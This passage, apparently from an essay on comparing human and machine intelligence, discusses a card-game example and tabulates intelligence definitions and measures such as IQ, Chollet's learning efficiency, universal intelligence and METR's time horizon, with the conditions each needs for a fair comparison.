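A tester can immediately say that the system works faster. Whether it also learns more efficiently, in Chollet's sense, depends on how much the new game shares with the thousands the system trained on, and on how much Maya had learned from a lifetime of playing cards. The universal intelligence measure does not account for training or time taken, and treats the game as one environment among infinitely many. A psychologist could compare Maya with other people and cautiously guess at her other abilities, but the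 same guess about the system would need evidence from other AI systems. To compare tactics, the tester would first check that both know the same rules and then count how often each picks the best move available.

The definitions and measures therefore require different conditions for a comparison between people and machines:

| Definition or measure | What it compares | What the tester must hold equal | One number? |
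|---|---|---|---|
| Three-part definition | Distance, speed and tactical use of knowledge | Tasks, required accuracy, time limit and knowledge supplied | Only with chosen weights |
| General ability (*g*) and IQ | Standing within a population | Population, testing conditions and what each question measures | Yes |
| Hendrycks and colleagues' ten abilities | Coverage of the abilities of a well-educated adult | Test questions and rules about tools | Yes, or ten separate scores |
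| Chollet's learning efficiency | Experience needed to gain new skills | Range of tasks, required skill and prior knowledge | Yes |
| Universal intelligence | Expected reward across all computable environments | Reference machine and limits on total reward | Yes, but nobody can calculate it exactly |
| Newell's knowledge level | How well choices fit goals and knowledge | Goals, knowledge and available options | Yes, for a fixed set of choices |
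| METR's time horizon | Length of human task completed at a stated success rate | Tasks, success rate and the group of people timed | Yes |
| General scales | Level of each demand that a system meets half the time | Rating rules and, for human levels, the reference population | No, a profile of 18 |
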